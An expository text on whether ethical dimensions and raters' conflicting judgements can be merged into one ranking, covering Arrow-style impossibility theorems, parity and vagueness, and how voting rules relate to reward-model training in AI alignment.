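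In their own account, whether the dimensions combine into one ordering depends on the number of admissible functions. If there are none, people can say that one act is more ethical than another in some respect, but not overall. If there is exactly one, there is a single correct ordering, and Ana or Ben is wrong. If there are several, "more ethical" is vague, which they tentatively think is the usual case.

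### Arrow's theorem

A famous proof suggests that there might be no admissible functions at all. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1951, in work on how a group could combine its members' preferences. Applied to dimensions, it concerns six conditions on an aggregation function:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Orders only | The function uses only the order of the options on each dimension. It ignores how far apart they are, and it never compares an amount on one dimension with an amount on another. |
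| Ranking | The overall ordering is always complete and transitive. |
| Unrestricted domain | The function gives a result for every possible combination of orderings on the dimensions. |
| Weak Pareto | An option that is higher than another on every dimension is higher overall. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two options depends only on how those two compare on each dimension, and not on any third option. |
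| Non-dictatorship | There is no single dimension on which being higher always makes an option higher overall, whatever the other dimensions show. |

Arrow proved that no function meets all six conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of dimensions greater than one. The theorem also holds with raters in place of dimensions, which was its original form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that it also covers one person who applies several criteria.

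Asking raters about each dimension separately doesn't avoid the problem. List (2002), in *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem*, studied procedures that combine rankings across both raters and dimensions. He assumed that, within each dimension, the options lie along a line and every rater ranks them lower the further they are from that rater's favourite. Even then, any procedure that meets conditions like Arrow's makes one dimension dominant.

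The clinic can illustrate why the theorem holds. Act C gives the doses to people who had booked them, and a third dimension is how far the clinic keeps its promises:

| | Harm avoided | Fairness | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Act B | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Act C | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Majority rule, which puts one act above another if it does better on most dimensions, can produce a *majority cycle*. For example, A might beat B on harm and promises, B might beat C on harm and fairness, and C might beat A on fairness and promises. Majority rule therefore fails the condition that requires a ranking, though it meets all the others.

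More complicated rules also let one dimension outweigh the other two. Suppose a rule follows harm and promises whenever they agree on the order of two acts. A is better than B on both, so the rule ranks A above B. If it ranks C below A, harm alone decides the order of A and C, because C is better than A on the other two dimensions. If it ranks C level with A or above it, then C is also above B, and promises alone decide the order of B and C, because B is better than C on the other two.

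By independence, that dimension will settle the same pair whenever each dimension ranks the pair as it did before. It also settles other pairs. Say harm alone puts A above C, and an act D is below C on every dimension. Since A is above C and C is above D, A must be above D, even if D is higher than A on fairness and promises. Repeating this step with other acts makes harm a dictator. If harm and promises together do not settle the order when they agree, similar reasoning makes fairness the dictator.

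People seem to talk sensibly about what is more ethical overall, so at least one of the conditions probably doesn't apply to "ethical". D'Ambrosio and Hedden find weak Pareto almost impossible to deny. Without non-dictatorship, the smallest difference in harm could outweigh any difference in fairness. They also find independence plausible. Ruling out unrealistic combinations of orderings doesn't help much, because weaker versions of unrestricted domain lead to similar theorems. They therefore think it best to give up either the requirement that the result be a ranking or the restriction to using only the order of options on each dimension.

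### Giving up part of the ranking

Giving up transitivity would make majority rule possible. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that "better than" isn't transitive, though most philosophers reject this view. If they are right and "more ethical" works the same way, a rater whose answers form a circle may have made no mistake, and there is no correct ranking to recover from the labels.

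A theorem by Kenneth May seems to support majority rule, because no other rule meets a short list of attractive conditions, including that every dimension counts the same. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that this condition makes sense for voters, who deserve equal treatment, but not for dimensions, which are not owed fairness. Avoiding harm, for example, may matter more than keeping bookings.

A milder approach is to keep transitivity for "more ethical than" and drop it only for "equally ethical". This gains little. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if Arrow's other conditions hold, there must be a group of dimensions such that an option higher on all of them is higher overall, and an option higher on any one of them can't be lower overall. If the group includes all three of the clinic's dimensions, A, B and C come out equally ethical.

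If we give up completeness instead, we get a partial ranking. The natural rule is then that one act is at least as ethical as another only if it is at least as high on every dimension. Under this rule, no two of A, B and C can be compared. The rule also wouldn't rank saving a thousand lives above doing nothing if saving them was very slightly less fair.

The rule leaves more pairs uncompared as dimensions are added. If the orders on different dimensions were unrelated and had no ties, it would compare half of all pairs with two dimensions, one pair in 16 with five, and one in 512 with ten. Real dimensions are often related, since harmful acts tend to be unfair too, so the rule would compare more pairs than this. Still, D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that ordinary comparatives leave so many pairs uncompared.

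### Comparing amounts

Raters can also give scores, which carry more information than orders. If option A scores three points better than B on harm, and B scores four points better than A on fairness, a weighted average with weight w on harm and 1 − w on fairness puts A higher when 3w > 4(1 − w). The weight therefore sets how many points on fairness offset one point on harm.

This removes the majority cycle. With equal weights on the three dimensions, A totals 17, B 16 and C 15. Arrow's first condition rules out such sums because it lets only the order of the scores on each dimension count. Changing the scores for promises from 6, 4 and 8 to 5, 4 and 10 keeps the order on that dimension, but C then comes first with 17. The sum is therefore meaningful only if the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful. The economist Amartya Sen showed that rules such as the weighted sum can meet all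 of Arrow's other conditions once people can compare gaps on different dimensions.

The weights have no meaning apart from the scales. If Ana and Ben scored fairness out of 20 instead of ten, A would get 6 and B would get 14, and A would rank higher only if w was more than 8/11, or about 0.73. Ben, with his weight of 0.65, would then rank B higher, so a researcher who asks raters for their weights has to tell them which scales the scores use. Raters may also have no fixed weights to report, as the results of Lemli and Landy's matching task suggested.

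If each scale has a true zero and no negative scores, a rater could raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results instead of using a weighted sum. This method, called Cobb–Douglas aggregation, gives the same order whatever units the scales use. It penalises a low score on any one dimension more than adding does, so A needs a weight of more than 0.64 on harm to beat B. Two raters who both give harm a weight of 0.6 will therefore rank A and B differently if one adds and the other multiplies. Adding gives A 6.0 and B 5.8, while multiplying gives A 5.4 and B 5.7.

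Multiplication is less suitable if scores can be negative, as they might be for an act that causes harm instead of avoiding it. D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a proof that no function can then meet the conditions that lead to Cobb–Douglas aggregation without letting one dimension override all the others.

### Dimensions on different types of scale

These methods assume that harm and fairness are measured on the same kind of scale. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) ask what happens if they aren't. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. An *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, also lets us compare the gaps between values, but its zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A *ratio* scale, such as weight in kilograms, also has a true zero. The clinic could measure harm avoided on a ratio scale by counting the illnesses prevented,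 but it might only be able to rank the plans by fairness.

A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya makes this look like a serious problem. It applies when the dimensions fall into two or more groups and amounts in different groups can't be compared. Its conditions are similar to Arrow's, with two main additions. Tiny changes in scores must not cause jumps in the overall ordering, and changes that count only as changes of units under the scale types must not affect it. Under these conditions, one group of dimensions determines the whole ranking, and the others don't even break ties. If that group consisted only of harm, two plans that prevented the same number of illnesses would be ranked as equally ethical, even if one was much fairer.

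The clinic could ignore the number of illnesses and use only the order of the plans on harm, but that would throw away useful information and bring back Arrow's problem. Or it could turn the fairness order into numbers by counting how many plans are less fair than each one. Those numbers would be arbitrary, because they would depend on which other plans people had proposed. The clinic could also allow sudden jumps, but Hedden and Nebel find the results too extreme for most concepts. For example, a tiny loss on one dimension could outweigh any gain on another.

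Hedden and Nebel think the real mistake is in the condition about units. Suppose the recorded length, width and height of every object double. Either someone has switched from inches to half-inches or the objects have grown. A switch of units shouldn't affect any ordering, but real growth might. The theorem uses bare numbers, which are the same in both cases. Hedden and Nebel replace them with quantities such as 5 kilograms, so that any change in the quantities is a real one. They see no general reason why such changes shouldn't affect the overall ordering.

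Without that condition, many aggregation functions are possible, including some that mix different types of scale. This answers the argument that "more ethical" can't have an overall ordering, but it doesn't identify the right function. Hedden and Nebel say there may be no fact about which function applies to a given concept.

### A slightly better plan

Suppose every weight on harm from 0.50 to 0.65 is admissible. The clinic now considers A+, which is the same as A except that people can appeal if they don't get a dose. A+ scores 8 on harm avoided and 3.5 on fairness.

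| Weight on harm avoided | A | A+ | B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 5.75 | 6.00 | B, A+, A |
| 0.55 | 5.75 | 5.98 | 5.90 | A+, B, A |
| 0.65 | 6.25 | 6.43 | 5.70 | A+, A, B |

A+ ranks above A at every admissible weight. But neither is clearly above or below B, because their order relative to B changes with the weight.

Neither A nor B is clearly more ethical, but they don't seem to be equally ethical either. If they were, anything more ethical than A would also be more ethical than B, and A+ is more ethical than A but not clearly more ethical than B. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the *small-improvement argument*. In one of her examples, suppose neither a career in law nor a career in philosophy is better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the law career slightly better than it was, but not necessarily better than the philosophy career.

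The argument depends on A+ being more ethical than A. In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz (2023) defend the principle behind this step: an option is better overall if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others. Chang has challenged the principle. For example, adding pleasure to a life might make the life worse by unbalancing it. Hedden and Muñoz reply that balance should then count as a dimension too. If a life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, doubling its pleasure may lower its score for balance, so the principle doesn't apply.

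Half a point of fairness may also be too small a difference to matter. *Comparative Vagueness* (Silk 2017) describes a dim photograph that someone brightens in steps of 0.1 per cent. No single step seems to make it prettier, but 150 steps do. Silk suggests that one thing is prettier than another only if the difference passes some threshold. On this view, "as pretty as" is not transitive, because differences that are each below the threshold can add up to one above it.

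If "ethical" works like this, A and B could be equally ethical, and A+ could fail to beat B only because it improves on A too little. An experiment would therefore need an improvement large enough for raters to choose A+ over A reliably.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

There are at least four explanations of why neither A nor B is clearly more ethical. One possibility is that there is a single correct weight, such as 0.61, but nobody knows it. Chang doubts that ignorance explains every case. She imagines an appointments committee that has studied two philosophers' work in detail and concluded that neither shows more talent. Its members think they have good evidence that neither is better, so they aren't merely unsure. Anyone who blames ignorance has to explain why such careful judges are so often mistaken.

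Another explanation is *incomparability*. On this view, neither A nor B is more ethical overall, nor are they equally ethical. This accounts for the small-improvement argument, since improving A slightly needn't make it comparable to B.

Chang thinks A and B could still be comparable. She argues for a fourth relation, *parity*, which can hold between two things when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Her *chaining argument* starts with Mozart and an imaginary, very bad sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative, so the two are comparable. A long series of sculptors, each differing slightly from the last in one respect, leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. If no such small difference can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. But small improvements show that neither is more creative and that they aren't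 equally creative, so they must be on a par.

We can build a similar chain in the clinic example. A plan that scores 4 on harm avoided and 3 on fairness is below B on both dimensions, so it is clearly less ethical than B. Raising its score on harm avoided in tiny steps eventually turns it into A. If no step makes it incomparable with B, then A and B are comparable.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the puzzle about heaps. Adding one grain never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, but adding enough grains does. Similarly, "comparable with" may be vague, so that no single step clearly ends comparability even though the whole chain does. Chang anticipated a problem with vagueness, but Elson argues that her defence deals with only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

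The philosopher John Broome and others explain the same cases by saying that the comparative is vague but complete. At each admissible weight, either A is at least as ethical as B or B is at least as ethical as A. So it is determinately true that one is at least as ethical as the other, but indeterminate which. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are sympathetic to this view, partly because comparatives behave like other vague words. As its harm score rises from 4 to 10, the plan goes from clearly less ethical than B to clearly more ethical, with no obvious cutoff between them.

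One objection to this view is that vagueness seems to be a fact about words. If a clinic announced that "ethical" now means giving harm a weight of 0.6, its staff would still wonder whether to draw lots. Defenders can reply that the staff's question, "What should we do?", may be vague for the same reason.

Parity also needs a model other than a range of weights. Over the admissible range, A's total runs from 5.5 to 6.25 and A+'s from 5.75 to 6.43. These intervals overlap, so by themselves they don't show that A+ beats A at every weight. More generally, *Parity, interval value, and choice* proves that representing values by intervals is incompatible with parity.

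### What careful raters would answer

The four explanations have different implications for what careful raters should say about A and B:

| Explanation | "A is more ethical than B" | What careful raters should report |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | True or false, but nobody knows which | Uncertainty, which better arguments might reduce |
| Incomparability | False, and so is the reverse | Neither is more ethical, and they can't be compared |
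| Parity | False, and so is the reverse | Neither is more ethical, but they can be compared |
| Vague but complete | Neither determinately true nor determinately false | There is no clear answer, and either choice is acceptable |

A split vote between A and B fits all four explanations, but adding A+ can at least test whether A and B are exactly equal. If they are equal, and raters reliably notice the improvement, A+ should beat B about as often as it beats A.

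Suppose raters' weights are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.65. Then 52 per cent choose A over B, 74 per cent choose A+ over B, and everyone chooses A+ over A. The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce this pattern. The odds are 1.1 to 1 for A over B and 2.9 to 1 for A+ over B, so the model predicts odds of 2.9/1.1, or about 2.6 to 1, for A+ over A, which is 72.5 per cent of raters instead of 100.

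Such a pattern would show that A and B aren't exactly equal and that a single latent score for each act isn't enough, but not why raters' weights differ. Raters could be guessing at a correct weight, settling a vague question in different ways, or picking arbitrarily because they have to answer.

Giving raters more answers to choose from would help a little. Suppose they could choose "one is more ethical, but I don't know which", "neither is more ethical" or "they are exactly equal". If many careful raters chose "neither", that would count against the explanation that they just don't know which act is more ethical, as Chang's committee does. But a rater who thinks the comparison is vague may also choose "neither", meaning that neither is *clearly* more ethical. A follow-up question could ask whether one of the acts must be at least as ethical as the other. The answers would show what raters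 believe about the comparison, but those beliefs could also be wrong.

Researchers also have to avoid recording "neither" as a tie. That would make A equal to B and B equal to A+, which implies that A equals A+, although every rater puts A+ higher. In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden finds a related problem in ethics and decision theory. Some well-known arguments treat "not worse" as "at least as good", and when some options are on a par, this leads to cycles in which each option is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

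## What happens when raters' conflicting orderings are merged?

Even if every rater has a complete ordering and reports it accurately, a researcher who wants one ranking still has to merge orderings that conflict. The right way to merge them depends on why they conflict.

Merging raters' orderings is *estimation* if the raters are fallible judges of one true order, but *compromise* if they hold different standards, since their labels then don't reflect a single true order. We judge an estimate by how likely it is to be correct, and a compromise by how fairly it treats the people whose views went into it. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) associate the usual way of fitting scores to labels with estimation. They doubt that it suits AI systems, because people can legitimately disagree about how such systems should behave.

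### Estimating a true order

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose each juror has the same chance of being right, above one half but below 100 per cent, and they err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the jury grows.

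For example, suppose each rater has a 60 per cent chance of picking the truly more ethical of two acts. A majority of three raters is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98 per cent of the time. But if each rater has a 40 per cent chance, a majority of 101 is right 2 per cent of the time.

Shared errors also undermine the theorem. If 99 raters repeat the views of three commentators, with 33 raters following each, their majority is only as reliable as a majority of those three. Even raters who think for themselves may rely on the same evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models in which the majority's reliability then levels off below 100 per cent. For example, if one case description in ten is misleading, a million raters who trust the descriptions will be right at most about 90 per cent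 of the time.

Condorcet's assumptions are hard to check for moral comparisons, because nobody has an answer key to show whether raters do better than chance. The philosopher Franz Dietrich has argued that nobody can have evidence for both assumptions at once, even when both are true.

The theorem covers one pair at a time, and majorities on several pairs can form a cycle. Suppose 60 of 100 raters say perjury is worse than libel, 60 say libel is worse than smuggling, and 55 say smuggling is worse than perjury. The *Kemeny rule* picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels. Ranking perjury as worst, then libel, then smuggling contradicts 40 + 40 + 55 = 135 of the 300 labels, and every other ranking contradicts at least 145.

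H. Peyton Young showed in the 1980s that the Kemeny rule also gives a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the ranking that would make the observed labels most probable if it were true. If each label is right with probability p, independently of the others, a true ranking that contradicts d of N labels would produce those labels with probability

p^(N−d) × (1 − p)^d

Suppose each label independently matches the correct ranking with probability p. If p is more than one half, the labels are most probable under the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them. If p is 0.6, each extra contradiction divides that probability by 1.5, so ten more contradictions make the labels about 58 times less probable.

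This argument needs the same assumptions as the jury theorem. If many raters underestimate how wrong smuggling is because they all saw the same film about a sympathetic smuggler, the formula still treats their labels as independent evidence. The Kemeny rule also produces a ranking even when the raters have no common order for it to estimate.

### Finding a fair compromise

Majority rule can also be defended without assuming a true order. May's theorem is more convincing here than it was for dimensions such as harm and fairness, because it requires every input to count equally, and raters have a claim to equal treatment. Its other main conditions are that the rule treats both options alike and always responds to extra support.

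Another argument for majority rule is that it leaves the fewest people on the losing side, so it does the most good if everyone has the same amount at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that if the stakes differ, each vote should count in proportion to the voter's stake. Suppose 55 raters prefer A to B and 45 prefer B to A, but the 45 have twice as much at stake. B then wins by 90 to 55. A researcher who wanted to apply these weights would have to ask raters about their stakes separately.

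Both arguments concern two options. With three or more, methods that all seem fair can produce different rankings.

### When majorities and scores disagree

Suppose 55 per cent of raters rank three acts A, B, C and the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. Everyone judges every pair and answers consistently.

When A is compared with B or with C, 55 per cent of the labels favour A, and all the labels comparing B with C favour B. Majorities therefore rank the acts A, B, C. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels, gives the same result. With 100 raters, this ranking contradicts 90 labels, and the next best, B, A, C, contradicts 100.

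A *Borda score* is an option's average share of wins against all the others, and it gives a different winner:

| | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

The Bradley–Terry model also puts B first if every pair gets the same number of labels. The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, because otherwise raising or lowering that option's score would improve the fit. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins than one with a lower score, because it does better against every common rival and wins more than half of their direct comparisons. So ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation behind this result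 already appears in Zermelo's work on the model.

In this example the fitted scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. They match the totals but not the individual votes:

| Pair | Actual share for the first option | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 45% | 63% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Each prediction is off by 18 percentage points. If a single set of Bradley–Terry scores had produced the labels, the majorities, the Kemeny rule and the Borda scores would all have given the same order with enough labels. A clear conflict between them is therefore evidence that the raters differ by more than noise around one set of scores. The Kemeny rule's assumptions also fail here. If A, B, C were the true order and raters erred independently on 30 per cent of labels, about 30 of the 100 should have put C above B, but none did.

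Most raters support A, but 45 per cent put it last, while nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable options, and they mention the classic complaint that this rewards bland options over distinctive ones. In a ranking of acts by how ethical they are, a "bland" act might be one that no group strongly objects to. Some people would want such acts at the top, while others would say the method had overridden the majority's considered view.

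Borda scores also depend on which other options are in the comparison. Without C, A beats B by 55 to 45, so B comes first only because the comparison includes C, which every rater ranks below B. If the researcher keeps C and adds a slightly worse copy of A, which everyone ranks just below A, then A's score rises to 0.70, B's falls to 0.63, and A comes first. Halpern and colleagues think this problem is especially likely with chatbot replies, because a language model often produces many near-copies of the same answer.

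The sampling of pairs also affects the ranking, for the same reason. If the researcher draws both options in each pair at random but draws C less than a tenth of the time, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A first, even though no rater has changed their mind.

To remove noise, AI developers often replace the labels on each pair with a single majority label before they fit the model. This also changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fit then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first again.

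### Homicide and rape

A real example of this is Thurstone's scale, which ranked rape as more serious than homicide, even though 56 per cent of the students judged homicide more serious when they compared the two directly.

Thurstone suggested that unreliable data might explain this, which is possible because 56 per cent is only about two standard errors from an even split.

But his method could produce the reversal even with perfect data. A majority of 56 per cent corresponds to 0.15 on the normal curve, which is added to homicide's total and subtracted from rape's. Rape's score therefore starts 0.30 behind and has to make up the difference in comparisons with the other 17 offences. One lopsided comparison could be enough. To use invented figures, if 97 per cent of the 266 students thought rape worse than vagrancy and 94 per cent thought homicide worse than vagrancy, rape would gain 0.33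 on homicide, although the two shares differ by only eight students.

Counting wins instead would make the reversal less sensitive to near-unanimous votes, but it could still happen. Rape would need to make up 12 percentage points over 17 comparisons, or about two students in each.

Adjusting the spreads of the students' impressions can't reconcile the scale with the direct vote. Thurstone's formula always predicts a majority for the offence with the higher mean, whatever the spreads are. The scale's prediction for this vote was therefore off by at least six points.

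One possible explanation is that the students disagreed about homicide in particular, perhaps because some were thinking of murder and others of a killing in a fight or by accident. If a minority placed homicide below several other offences, it would get fewer votes in those comparisons while still winning the direct vote. The published shares don't show whether this happened.

Whether homicide or rape belongs at the top depends on what the scale is for. The direct vote is the right choice for finding out what most students would say about these two crimes. But a scale that gets this pair wrong might still be reasonable to use for predicting their judgements of all 171 pairs, if its other predictions are good.

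### Differences the model can't see

Models trained on current preference data usually have no information about who gave each label. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, including the rater's identity, their mood and the instructions they received.

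A Bradley–Terry fit provably ranks options by Borda score, whatever the hidden context is. The proof assumes that every pair is compared equally often, that labels are unlimited, and that the model can give each option any score. It also adds a small penalty for large scores, which guarantees a single best-fitting set of scores even if raters are unanimous on some pairs.

An option's Borda score can also be read as the share of the other options that a rater ranks below it, averaged over all raters. In the 55/45 example, 55 per cent of raters rank B above half of the other options and 45 per cent rank it above all of them, so its score is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.725. The score depends only on where each rater places the option, so information about how strongly raters feel is lost.

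Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. It could mention the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students, but most of its users have high incomes and prefer other information. Suppose 20 per cent of users would gain 20 points from hearing about the grant, and the other 80 per cent would lose one point because it bores them. Mentioning the grant would benefit users by 3.2 points on average, but 80 per cent of labels would favour leaving it out.

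The fit puts options in order of average value if raters' departures from each option's average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option, except for some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about ordinary advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method based only on pairwise labels can always recover the order of average values, even with unlimited labels.

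The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to lie. In the 55/45 example, A's supporters could claim that C is more ethical than B. The scores would then be 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, so A would win, although nobody thinks C is more ethical than B. To do this, raters would have to know how the researcher uses their labels. Crowdworkers usually don't, but members of an organised campaign might.

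Combining answers to different questions also creates hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some labels record which chatbot reply is more helpful and honest, while others record which is more harmless. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1 per cent for a model trained on both.

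They then trained models to give each reply a range of scores instead of a single one, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. In one version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the combined set. The drop revealed a conflict, even though the model had no information about which question each label answered. But such a drop can't show that the conflict comes from lasting differences between raters, because the paper's definition of hidden context also covers ordinary noise.

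When the researchers judged each reply by the bottom of its range of scores, another version of the model scored the harmful reply higher only 13.4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, slightly below the 68.2 per cent of the standard model trained on the combined labels. This compromise differs from the Borda rule because it marks down replies that do badly by either standard.

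### How much value a merged ranking can lose

If the aim is to choose the option with the highest average value to raters, we can calculate how far a method might fall short. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best option's average value to that of the option the method chooses. A distortion of 2 means that the method might choose an option with only half the highest possible average value.

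Each rater is assumed to value every option between 0 and 1 and to choose according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A number β sets how consistently raters pick the option they value more. If β is 5, a rater picks an option they value at 1 over one they value at 0 in 99.3 per cent of cases, but over one they value at 0.9 in only 62 per cent.

If each rater gives one label, every possible method has a distortion of at least

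(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5.0 when β is 10. The worst case gets worse as raters become steadier, because their labels then carry less information about how strong each preference is. If the 55 per cent who rank A above B value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 45 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1, B is much better on average (0.945 against 0.55). Perfectly steady raters would give A 55 per cent of the labels. Raters with a β of 5 would give A only 35 per cent, because those who barely prefer A would often pick B.

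The methods differ in how close they come to this limit. Gölz and colleagues compare Borda, the rule that standard reward model training follows, with *maximal lotteries*, which picks an option at random, using probabilities set so that no rival option or mixture would beat the result on average. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, maximal lotteries always picks it.

| Method | Distortion when any option is available | Distortion when the AI model must stay close to its starting point |
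|---|---|---|
| Borda (standard reward model) | At least about β, and at most of the order of β² | Grows exponentially with β, or has no limit that depends on β alone |
| Maximal lotteries | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The approximations hold for large β. Whether Borda's distortion has a limit in the right-hand column depends on how developers choose the pairs.

These are worst cases, so they don't show what usually happens. Maximal lotteries would also pick A if perfectly steady raters ranked the acts as in the 55/45 example, even if B was far better on average. The calculation also requires that one person's values can be compared with another's, which Arrow denied. A researcher who thinks a fair compromise should follow the majority has no reason to count a lower average value as a failure.

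### When the model overrules everyone

A merged ranking should at least place one option above another when every rater does. This is the weak Pareto condition, applied to raters. The Bradley–Terry fit satisfies it if each option has its own score and every pair gets the same number of labels, because an option that everyone ranks higher also wins more comparisons. But reward models must score replies that no rater has seen, so they calculate scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues proved that this can violate the condition.

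They studied *linear* models, whose scores are weighted sums of the features. Their proof uses six options, but four are enough. Suppose raters compare four replies to the friend with the bad haircut, each scored for bluntness and for useful advice. Sixty per cent of raters give bluntness a weight of 1 and advice a weight of 3. The other 40 per cent only want to avoid bluntness, so they give it a weight of −1 and advice a weight of 0.

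| Reply | Bluntness | Advice | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 600 | 400 | 1,800 | −600 | 1,270 |
| X | 400 | 400 | 1,600 | −400 | 980 |
| Y | 200 | 200 | 800 | −200 | 490 |
| Z | 198 | 201 | 801 | −198 | 488 |

Every rater thinks Z is better than Y, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the labels on all six pairs ranks Y above Z because it gives bluntness about 1.45 times as much weight as advice (the last column sets the weight of advice to 1). The weights mostly reflect disagreements over replies that differ a lot. Y and Z are so similar that ranking them wrongly hardly affects the fit.

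The result also fails *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the merged ranking to match the majority on every pair whenever the model can represent such a ranking. Here the majority's ranking is W, X, Z, Y. Ge and colleagues proved that the same failures can occur with a broad class of convex fitting methods, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with a similar one doesn't help. Fitting the model to majority labels restores majority consistency, but no linear rule that uses only those labels can guarantee unanimity.

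One rule that satisfies both conditions fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the option with the most majority wins that a linear model can place there without contradicting a unanimous judgement. It assumes that, for each rater, some set of weights can reproduce that rater's ranking. The Kemeny rule doesn't satisfy both conditions, because it can overrule a unanimous judgement when the model has to be linear.

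In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that unanimity can fail even with models more flexible than linear ones, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and suitable limits on their weights. For polynomials, their counterexample needs only three raters, though the number of options grows with the degree. They showed that linear models do satisfy unanimity if the differences between compared options point equally in all directions and are all the same size, but majority consistency can still fail under these conditions.

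A linear model cannot always reproduce raters' rankings. For example, three options with feature values of 0, 1 and 2 have six possible rankings, but a linear model can produce only two of them, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) let each option's score depart from the linear formula and look for the smallest total departure that satisfies the unanimous judgements and as many majority judgements as cycles allow. If the required gaps between scores are small enough (of the order of 1/m² for m options), the total departure stays below a fixed limit however many options there are.

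Those individual adjustments can't be applied to replies that nobody has labelled, so the researchers also designed a linear model that takes account of its own violations. On a dataset of real preferences, it violated unanimous and majority judgements 16.12 per cent less often than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, so most of the violations remained.

How much this matters depends on the number of raters. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimous agreement becomes less likely as raters are added, and they apply their results mainly to a few written principles, each of which acts as a voter. Violating the unanimity condition there would mean, for example, giving a higher score to a reply that is both less helpful and more harmful. With hundreds of human raters, majority consistency is more relevant but also more open to dispute. In the 55/45 example, any ranking that puts B first violates it,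 and some people would defend that ranking.

### A vote among a million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that merges people's moral judgements. They used data from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups they would prefer it to hit. The dataset has about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people. The system treats these choices as moral judgements, although visitors aren't asked which outcome is more ethical.

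It works in four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. Each outcome has 23 features, including the number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many are, say, pregnant women, male athletes or dogs.
2. The system fits a separate version of Thurstone's model to each person's answers. It assumes equal spreads and calculates an outcome's mean from a weighted sum of its features.
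3. It averages the 1.3 million sets of weights to get a single model.
4. When the car faces a new dilemma, the averaged model supplies an imaginary population of voters, and a voting rule picks the outcome.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in the last step. The outcome with the highest mean in the averaged model wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never makes an outcome do worse because someone ranked it higher. Borda and Copeland both meet these conditions, and under either rule the choice is also stable, meaning that removing losing outcomes doesn't change the winner.

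This doesn't contradict the 55/45 example, where Borda and Copeland disagree and removing C changes the Borda winner, because here averaging has already removed the conflict. The imaginary voters all vary around the same means with the same spread, so they can't form two camps. The compromise between raters happens in the third step, when the system averages the weights, and the theorem doesn't show that this step is fair. For example, people who answer consistently tend to get larger fitted weights, so they count for more in the average.

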